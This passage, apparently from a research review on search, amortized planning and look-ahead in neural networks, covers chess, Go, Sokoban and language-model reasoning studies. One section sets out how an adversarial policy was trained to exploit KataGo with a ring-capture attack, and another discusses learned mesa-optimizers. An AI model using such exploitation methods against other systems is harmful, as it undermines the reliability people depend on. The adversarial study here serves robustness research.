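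This is fairly direct evidence that search helps more in some states than in others, and that a forward pass that takes little compute can recognize many of the states where search is worthwhile. Muppidi and colleagues also ran the system on two graphics processors, one for the game and one for the planner, and obtained similar scores without retraining. However, their search relies on a perfect simulator of the game. The longest search time is also preset, so the experiments don't include states that might need a thousand times more computation than the rest.

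### An amortized planner that beats search

A robot that acts on camera images usually has no perfect simulator, but it can plan with a latent world model. This is a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action changes them. The robot compares the predicted result of a sequence of actions with the numbers for an image of the goal. A common way to search for a good sequence is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats for several rounds.

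*LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) replaces this repeated search with a trained planner. The planner network proposes a path of intermediate states between the current state and the goal, and a second network works out the actions that lead from each state to the next. LeFlow samples 64 such paths, simulates each once with the world model, and executes the one that ends closest to the goal. It uses exactly the same world model as CEM.

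| Task | Success with CEM | Success with LeFlow | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate between two rooms | 82.0% | 100.0% | 14.4× |
| Push a T-shaped block | 89.3% | 95.2% | 11.4× |
| Reach a point with a jointed arm | 68.0% | 86.8% | 11.8× |
| Move a cube with a robot arm | 73.3% | 100.0% | 4.5× |

LeFlow still compares candidates, but it always compares 64, so it is a fixed-cost policy. Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler planner that outputs one path without comparison. It succeeded in 95.5 percent of the block-pushing trials and 83.0 percent of the arm trials, more than CEM on both tasks. Comparison helped when the proposals were random samples. On the arm task, the success rate was 77.0 percent when executing the first sampled path and 87.5 percent when choosing among 64.

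The trained planner learned from thousands of recorded episodes which paths tend to reach a goal, whereas CEM starts from random actions on every query. An amortized planner can therefore beat search with much less computation per query, because it has more information. The tasks also suit amortization. The goals come from the same kind of episodes as the training data, and the plans are short, with the goal only 25 time steps ahead on most tasks. Huang and colleagues found no clear drop in performance on episodes excluded from the planner's training, but these resembled the others. They expect longer plans to be harder because the world model's prediction errors accumulate.

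CEM's results also vary between studies. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report 82 percent for the same world model with CEM on the arm task, where Huang and colleagues measured 68 percent. LeFlow would be only about five points ahead of the higher figure. LeFlow's speed advantage is much less sensitive to such differences.

### Search with a flawed score

Marino and colleagues found that a stronger optimizer tends to pick actions that a value network overrates. A search over plans has the same problem. In a simple example, one plan reaches the goal and has a true value of 1, all other plans have a true value of 0, and the model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each. Among ten bad plans, the highest score averages about 0.77, so the good plan usually scores higher. Among 1,000 bad plans, the highest score averages about 1.62, so a bad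 plan usually scores higher than the good one. Comparing more candidates makes the choice worse in this example, but in a real search more candidates can also include more good ones, so either effect may dominate.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured both effects for two published world models. In 144 episodes per task, they recorded the action sequences that CEM considered in its final round, then executed every one to check whether its score matched what happened. The small search used 5 rounds of 64 candidates, and the large one used 30 rounds of 300. The table gives their results for JEPA-WM, one of the two models.

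| Task and search | At least one candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| Maze, large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Block pushing, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Block pushing, large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In the maze, the small search had a successful plan among its final candidates in nine out of ten episodes, but the flawed score often ranked a failing plan first. The large search succeeded more often, mainly because most of its final candidates were good. Choosing its top-scored candidate was no better than picking one at random.

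Zhang and Li traced the errors by replacing the model's predicted result for each candidate with the actual result. They measured ranking quality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means doing as well as chance. In the maze, the figure improved from 0.61 to 0.06, so wrong predictions caused most of the errors. In block pushing, it improved only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even with perfect predictions the planner would have a poor measure of distance to the goal. On one robot-arm task, the top-scored sequence in a recorded set was worse than a random choice, with a figure of 1.99.

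Observing the real world can correct some of these mistakes. When the planner executed the first part of its plan, observed the result and planned again, success in the maze rose from 77.1 to 91.0 percent. Some of this improvement comes from new information rather than more computation.

Li and colleagues found cases in which more search reduced success. They tested a planner called INTACT, which starts from actions proposed by a trained network and refines them by search. It succeeded in 85 percent of trials on the arm task with its full budget of 9,000 candidate sequences, and in all of them with 3.3 percent of that budget. A plausible explanation is that the network's proposals were already good and that further refinement raised their scores while making the actions worse. But cutting another planner's budget to about a quarter lowered its success in block pushing from 95 to 89 percent,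 and the smallest budgets that passed Li and colleagues' tests ranged from 3.3 to 80 percent of the original.

Even a very large search can preserve an error in its evaluation. Monroe and Chalmers describe a chess game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its position as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. But the opponent had a fortress, a setup that the stronger side cannot break through. No move within reach of the search changed this, so the positions at the end of the search looked as favorable as the first. Stockfish continued to predict a win for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. In one forward pass, Monroe and Chalmers's network rated a draw most likely, at 76 percent, and chose the only move that preserved the draw. They picked this example to illustrate a strength of their network, so it does not show how often a forward pass corrects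 a search.

### Go positions that defeat superhuman programs

A more systematic failure appeared in Go, where search had added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which positions led it into mistakes. It won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. A skilled human player also learned the strategy and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

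In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses all of it. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so few appeared in KataGo's self-play training. People can handle the position by counting the empty points around the ring.

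Tree search can miss the capture because it uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the results, although in principle it should eventually reach positions where the stones are gone. Suppose the network gives the saving move a probability of 0.1 percent and an evaluation 0.4 points lower than its top-ranked move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With $c = 1$, the formula for tree search first selects the saving move when $0.001\sqrt{N(s)}$ reaches 0.4, which takes about 160,000 visits to that position. A search with 400 simulations would not try it. If the network misjudges several moves in a row, the search needs many visits at each of them.

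More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks, and one that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with other forms of the ring attack.

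## Evidence of planning inside a single forward pass

A chess network that finds a winning sacrifice in one forward pass may have learned what such positions look like, or it may work out the next few moves within its layers. Researchers can't tell which from the move alone, so they read and alter the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of this work concerns chess and Sokoban.

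### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can examine what it computes at a particular square. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the third move ends (counting each player's turn as a separate move).

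They tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not, using a method called activation patching:

1. Make a copy of the puzzle position with one small change, such as an extra piece. Choose a change that strongly affects the network's answer but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones.
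4. Measure how much the odds of the correct first move fall.

In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded this square, the first move's target and the changed square, then took the most important of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. Replacing the activations there lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

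They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often links the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did more damage than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. They trained a probe, a simple model that takes activations as input, to predict the third move's target square. It was 92 percent accurate, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

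The patching results are the strongest evidence, because a probe can find information the network never uses. But the puzzles are a selected set of difficult positions that the network gets right, and in 83 percent of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also follow only one line of play, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of a comparison between plans.

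*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines whether a chess network computes longer lines of play and alternative lines. A probe recovered some information about the fifth and seventh moves from the network's activations, but its accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each starting a different line. Disturbing the activations at the target square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to play the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to evaluate at least two continuations in one pass. Cruz does not claim to have distinguished true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

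### Correct moves that the last layers discard

A network may find the right line internally and still play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the same network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer already preferred the solution, but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate.

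Signs of look-ahead were still present. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. But the later layers increasingly favored safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3 percent.

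To test whether this preference caused the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The preference for safety is therefore a major cause of the errors.

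External search usually corrects these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that generates the network's training targets, the search gave an average of 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move. The search follows the sacrifice through to its outcome. In the forward pass, the result of look-ahead competes with rules of thumb that work in most positions.

### A plan in the memory of a Sokoban network

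Researchers know more about how planning works in a smaller network that plays Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), without giving it a simulator or a search procedure. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times before each action, so it applies nine layers in sequence, and its activations carry over from one game step to the next. It solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels, compared with 96 percent for a large feedforward network, which has no such memory.

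Guez and colleagues judged planning by the agent's behavior, while Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the agent's activations. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations at one square, which way the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. The predictions for the whole board usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

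Bush and colleagues then changed these plans by altering the agent's activations. They used 200 handmade levels in which a box could reach a target by a short or a long route, and the agent normally chose the short one. On squares along the short route, they altered the activations to represent "no box will leave this square." At the start of the long route, they added a representation of that route's direction. When they changed the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 80.6 percent of trials, compared with 4.1 percent for random changes of similar size.

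In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on standard difficult levels. Their changes redirected a box as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. The changes often failed when they would have pushed a box into a dead end. Their probe also predicted more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead.

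A later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the method in the network's weights. The plan is in certain channels, each of which holds one number per square. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and targets.
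2. Each time its layers run, it extends these segments forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns mainly when it can't.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths lead away from the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 random path channels cut the share by 41.3 percent.

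Whether this method is a search depends on how much comparison a search requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each complete plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search explicitly. The mechanism described in 2025 does choose between competing paths, but only locally and without calculating their lengths. It usually selects a shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner.

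### Extra steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues also let the trained network run for up to ten extra game steps before its first move, while the board stayed the same. It then solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7 percent with six extra steps and a slight decline beyond 16. When the network failed a level that it could solve with the extra steps, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the remaining boxes. Bush and colleagues found that the plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately as the extra steps went on.

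These experiments no longer test a fixed-cost policy. Each game step applies nine layers, so six extra steps add 54, and the network makes its first move after 63 layers. The weights and the board stay the same, but the extra computation can change the answer. As with tree search, an experimenter can preset the number of steps or allow more for a harder level.

The agent also varies how much it computes without intervention. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. The 2024 study compared these circles with other moments equally far into a game. At the start of a circle, the plan's accuracy score was about 51 percent, versus 68 percent at other moments, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Giving the network six extra steps at the start of a game eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles. The agent therefore tends to delay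 when its plan is poor, which is runtime deliberation. A feedforward network can't gain anything by waiting, because it restarts its computation at every step and returns the same answer for the same board.

Even so, the gain from waiting is modest. On the hardest set of levels, a larger recurrent network from Guez and colleagues solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes of total computing time, while a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

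### Why training might produce a search

Nobody programmed the Sokoban network to plan, so something in its training must have favored planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) offers compression as one explanation. It describes a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself performs optimization, as a compressed version of a complex policy. For example, a chess network doesn't need to store what to do in every position if it can store a method for finding a good move.

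Their argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose training can spend a total effort $P$ on $N$ different situations. Building a search that contributes $x$ in every situation costs $f(x)$, and training divides the remaining effort among the situations. Each situation then receives

$$x + \frac{P - f(x)}{N}.$$

Let $P = 1000$, and suppose that building a search with $x = 5$ uses 400 of it. With 10 situations, each receives 100 without the search and 65 with it, so the search isn't worthwhile. With 1,000 situations, each receives 1 without the search and 5.6 with it. More varied environments therefore favor learned search. This assumes that the amount used to build the search doesn't depend on $N$, the number of situations, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real network.

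Limited computation per step, however, favors rules of thumb over search. A search that needs 100 successive operations is useless in a pass that allows 15, while a rule of thumb can still earn some reward. Compression also saves less in a feedforward network, which needs a new copy of a routine in each layer that uses it. Leela's network has something like these copies. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the layers. Blocking the relevant heads from using the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. These heads probably have simpler uses too, so they are not copies of a complete search.

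The Sokoban network avoids much of this duplication because it reuses the same weights at every square and every time its layers run. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it is a mesa-optimizer, with a learned goal and an internal planning process. Their evidence makes it a good example of learned planning, but doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces search, because the game punishes hasty moves and the network's memory has the same layout as the board.

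### Longer plans and unfamiliar boards

The Sokoban method could in principle extend a path to any length, but the trained network has a limit. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network's output stage to handle boards of any size, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every board up to 15 by 15 and failed on those 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how many extra steps it had. In a varied collection of levels, it solved 221 of 486 that were no larger than its training boards, but 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions.

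The 2025 study found a partial remedy. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 kept longer paths stable and allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. The network therefore already had a method that could work at that size once researchers understood and adjusted it. A larger board with the same rules is also only mildly novel. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network trained separately on a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Cruz likewise leaves chess with modified rules to future work.

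Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that even when a probe detects strong signs of a model's future output, the model may have no "planning sites", places where altering the activations changes what it writes. The paper finds such sites only in models of particular sizes and architectures.

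## Language models with and without written reasoning

In a chess program, search is a separate piece of code that an experimenter can switch off. Language models have no such part, but most can write a chain of thought before they answer, which an experimenter can prevent. A model that has to answer at once is nearly a fixed-cost policy, while one that reasons first runs the same kind of network a variable number of times, usually more times for harder questions.

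A language model that answers without written reasoning is only nearly a fixed-cost policy, because each token of the answer takes another forward pass. A plan with 200 actions therefore gets more computation than a short one, and the earlier actions serve as a record of the model's progress. Only a one-token answer, such as "left" or "yes", comes from a single pass.

A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary one in more than the amount of computation it uses. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward correct answers. This training lengthens the reasoning, but it may also improve the network in other ways. Testing the same network with and without written reasoning avoids this problem, but a low score without reasoning may only mean that the network had little practice answering that way.

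### One network, two ways of answering

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) gives scores for two older OpenAI models, both when they wrote intermediate steps and when they gave only the final answer. Each prompt contained five solved examples. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and the multiplication of two numbers of equal length.

| Task | GPT-3.5, answer only | GPT-3.5, with steps | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, with steps |
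|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% | 62% | 44% | 91% |
| 4-digit multiplication | 2% | 43% | 4% | 77% |
| 5-digit multiplication | 0% | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 7-digit multiplication | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 9-digit multiplication | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer model could solve many of the word problems without written steps that the older model could solve only with them. Without steps, multiplication barely improved between the two models. With steps, GPT-4 multiplied most pairs of four-digit numbers correctly, but the benefit disappeared as the numbers grew. Long multiplication of two nine-digit numbers takes about 250 tokens of intermediate work, and one wrong digit can make the final answer wrong.

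*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that, without a chain of thought, ChatGPT-4 solved 24 percent of cognitive reflection tasks, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compares nine models on a wider range of problems, including calendar planning, navigation and NP-hard problems, and finds that all of these tasks can benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

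### Planning competitions

For several years, language models did badly on small planning tests, even when they wrote out their reasoning. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a commonly used collection, have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder tasks, generating 45 new ones in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Each model received the rules, the initial state and the goal in a formal planning language. It had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. Three classical planners, which use search algorithms written by researchers, had 30 minutes for each of the same tasks.

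Corrêa and colleagues also made an obfuscated version of every task by replacing all names with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use the meaning of words such as "truck" and "drive". The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
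| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 have no separate reasoning phase, and they were prompted to give only the plan. All the other language models in the table reason before answering. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart, in April and August 2025, but GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on reasoning problems probably explains the difference. But they ran every model with its default settings, so the test cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the extra computation.

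The language models did especially well in domains where one simple routine works for every task. In Spanner, an agent collects spanners on its way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts there, so the routine is to pick up every spanner it passes. GPT-5 and the two newest Gemini models solved all 45 tasks, while the planners solved between 15 and 38. In Sokoban, where a wrong move can make a task unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

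Miconic, an elevator domain, is a less obvious case. Taking passengers to their floors one at a time always works, and all three planners solved every task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36 of 45. Miconic plans can have more than 1,400 steps, so the model may have found a correct method but made an error while writing out the plan. Still, GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps.

Users can read the Gemini models' reasoning. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts all the blocks on the table and then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up, a general policy that needs hardly any comparison of alternatives. Written reasoning can therefore help by letting a model carry out a known method and track the state. This is runtime deliberation but not search, so a gain from written reasoning is not in itself evidence that the task requires search.

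The random names made tasks less familiar without changing their structure. With them, GPT-5 solved 26 percent fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on these versions and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so extra computation may have partly made up for the lost familiarity. It also identified four of the domains by their structure, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, and may have used what it learned about them in training. But it never identified the other four, and it solved 134 tasks in those domains, down from only 141. Newly invented rules would be a stricter test, because all eight domains existed before these models were trained.

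Classical planners still have two advantages. They typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. They are also much better at finding shortest plans, which this test did not require.

### Training the reasoning away

If a model answers better after reasoning, developers can try to train it to give the better answers directly. This is amortization with the model as its own teacher. In the simplest method, the model answers each question several times with reasoning. Developers keep the answers on which most attempts agree, then train the model to give those answers without reasoning.

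Researchers tried this with Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat on tasks that included joining the last letters of several words. The model got 30.0 percent of these right when it answered directly and 44.5 percent when it first rephrased the question. After training on filtered answers from the rephrasing method, it got 98.0 percent right without rephrasing. Training on filtered direct answers raised the score to 69.5 percent, so some of the gain came from practice on the task alone.

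In another task, the model had to determine whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips. The slow method raised its accuracy from 56.1 to 77.2 percent, and the trained model scored 75.7 percent, keeping nearly all of the gain. The same approach worked for judging which of two chatbot responses was better. The trained judge generated only four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the slow procedure used to train it.

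The method failed on GSM8K, possibly in part because only about 57 percent of the answers the model learned from were correct. Leaving out the steps also removes information about how to reach the answer, which matters more when the calculation has several stages.

Deng and colleagues therefore keep the steps at first and remove them gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, their model initially learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 and then the result, 408. (It writes all numbers backwards, because carrying starts with the last digit.) They then delete the first token of the intermediate work and continue training until the model can work without it. They repeat this with each remaining token until only the question and the answer are left. In practice, they remove several tokens per pass through the data.

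*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which trains a second network to predict the internal activations of a teacher network that writes out the steps. The table compares the methods on GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters.

| Digits per number | Writes steps | Trained on answers only | Predicts teacher's activations | Steps gradually removed |
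|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | not tested | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | not tested | 99% |

Memorization cannot explain the last row, because the network trained on 808,000 of the about $8 \times 10^{17}$ pairs of nine-digit numbers, or one in a trillion. It must have learned a method that its layers carry out while it writes the digits of the answer. The network is 11 times faster than the version that writes out the steps. The result also fits the limits on constant-depth networks, because multiplication amounts to adding several shifted numbers, which shallow threshold circuits can do.

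A network of the same size, trained on answers alone, got every nine-digit product wrong. Its training therefore caused the failure, and training may also explain GPT-4's score of zero on this task. Better training can also make up for a much smaller network. A network with 2 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic without steps, reached 90 percent accuracy on five-digit multiplication, which is lower than GPT-2 Small's accuracy after gradual removal of the steps.

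On seven-digit multiplication, the network did worse if training removed the steps from the end instead of the beginning, or removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight. With 11-digit numbers, it could not learn to multiply without writing any steps. A version that still wrote some steps was more than 70 percent accurate and four times as fast as writing all of them.

Word problems benefited less. The following scores are for GSM8K.

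| Network | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Writes steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Gradual removal recovered a little under half of the benefit of writing steps for Mistral 7B and almost none for Phi-3. The length of the reasoning cannot explain the incomplete recovery, because the typical GSM8K solution in this data set has only 24 tokens of intermediate work, about a tenth as many as nine-digit multiplication. A more likely cause is that multiplication always uses the same operations in the same order, while each word problem requires the model to choose the operations and pass results from one to the next. There was also less training data for the word problems, so the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

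These experiments cover arithmetic, short puzzles and judgments of text. None of them removes written reasoning from a model that solves hard planning tasks, so they do not show how much of Gemini's or GPT-5's planning ability could fit into a direct answer.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The models had up to 64,000 tokens per answer and 25 attempts at each size of four puzzles:

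- The Towers of Hanoi with $n$ disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row have to change places. The shortest solution has $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing, in which $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World, another version of Blocksworld.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles, though the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a larger puzzle size.

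The same pattern appeared when both kinds of model had the same total number of tokens. An ordinary model writes less per attempt, so it could make more attempts, and Shojaee and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. On large puzzles, many short attempts and a few long ones both failed.

Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that the models wrote more reasoning as puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. They were also surprised that giving the models the solution algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

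Lawsen (2025) disputed this in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote largely with the language model Claude Opus. His first objection concerns output length. At about 10 tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens, and the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take 82,000, more than the models could write. Some models also deliberately cut long solutions short and wrote that the pattern continued.

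This objection explains failures with 13 or more disks, but most models failed before nine disks. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges the difference and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge their own limits.

Accumulated errors could also explain the sudden collapse, even if the model's ability to choose each move stays the same. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time, regardless of the number of disks. Its probability of completing the 31 moves for five disks is $0.99^{31}$, or 73 percent. The probability falls to 28 percent for seven disks, 8 percent for eight and about 0.003 percent for ten. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors and relates a puzzle's difficulty to the growth of its solution, the number of possible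 actions and how local the effects of a move are.

A constant error rate per move cannot fully explain the failures, because the first mistake would then come at about the same move for every number of disks. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th move with 12.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models know the recursive method, and it may explain why being given the algorithm didn't help them. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model can recall it without working anything out. The computer running the program also makes the 32,767 moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out the method itself.

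In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-length explanation more directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for the next few moves, and repeated this from the resulting position. No single answer had to be long, but the success rate still fell sharply at around eight disks. In this setup, the model acts as a policy that may reason before each group of moves. The rule for choosing the next move needs only one step per disk, so neither the output limit nor the difficulty of the choice explains the failure.

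They then had two copies of the model take turns. Performance got worse, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks. In most failed trials the copies made only legal moves but kept going back and forth between the same positions, like the robot that keeps switching its lamp on and off.

The criticism of River Crossing is stronger. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all larger groups, but the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with that boat. They counted every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

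This is probably because the larger boat permits a simple routine. Two pairs cross, then one pair returns to fetch the next, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, the solution is far shorter, but no such routine works and most sequences of moves reach dead ends. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much deliberation a puzzle requires.

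Lawsen makes a similar point about Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but the scoring accepted any valid one. The models may have been trying to solve a harder problem than the scoring required.

Some of the original findings hold despite these objections. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long but simple procedure, even when they had the procedure and enough room to write it out. Claude also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few examples of this puzzle. The decline in reasoning near the point of failure is harder to interpret, because stopping early is sensible when a puzzle is impossible or its answer is too long to fit.

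The evidence for a fundamental barrier is weak because it comes from a few models on four puzzles, one of which often had no solution. Corrêa and colleagues later found that newer models could write valid plans of several hundred steps. They used different tasks, so the newer models might still fail on the Towers of Hanoi, but the result shows that not all language models fail after about 100 moves.

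### Generating and checking answers

Shojaee and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, and they relied on a simulator to identify the correct attempt. A user without a simulator would have to guess which answer to keep. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful when the answers are easier to check.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 40 percent of independent attempts. The majority answer from 11 attempts is then right only 25 percent of the time. If a reliable checker can pick out a correct attempt, the chance of success is $1 - 0.6^{11}$, or 99.6 percent. If each attempt is instead right 60 percent of the time, the majority answer from 11 attempts is right 75 percent of the time.

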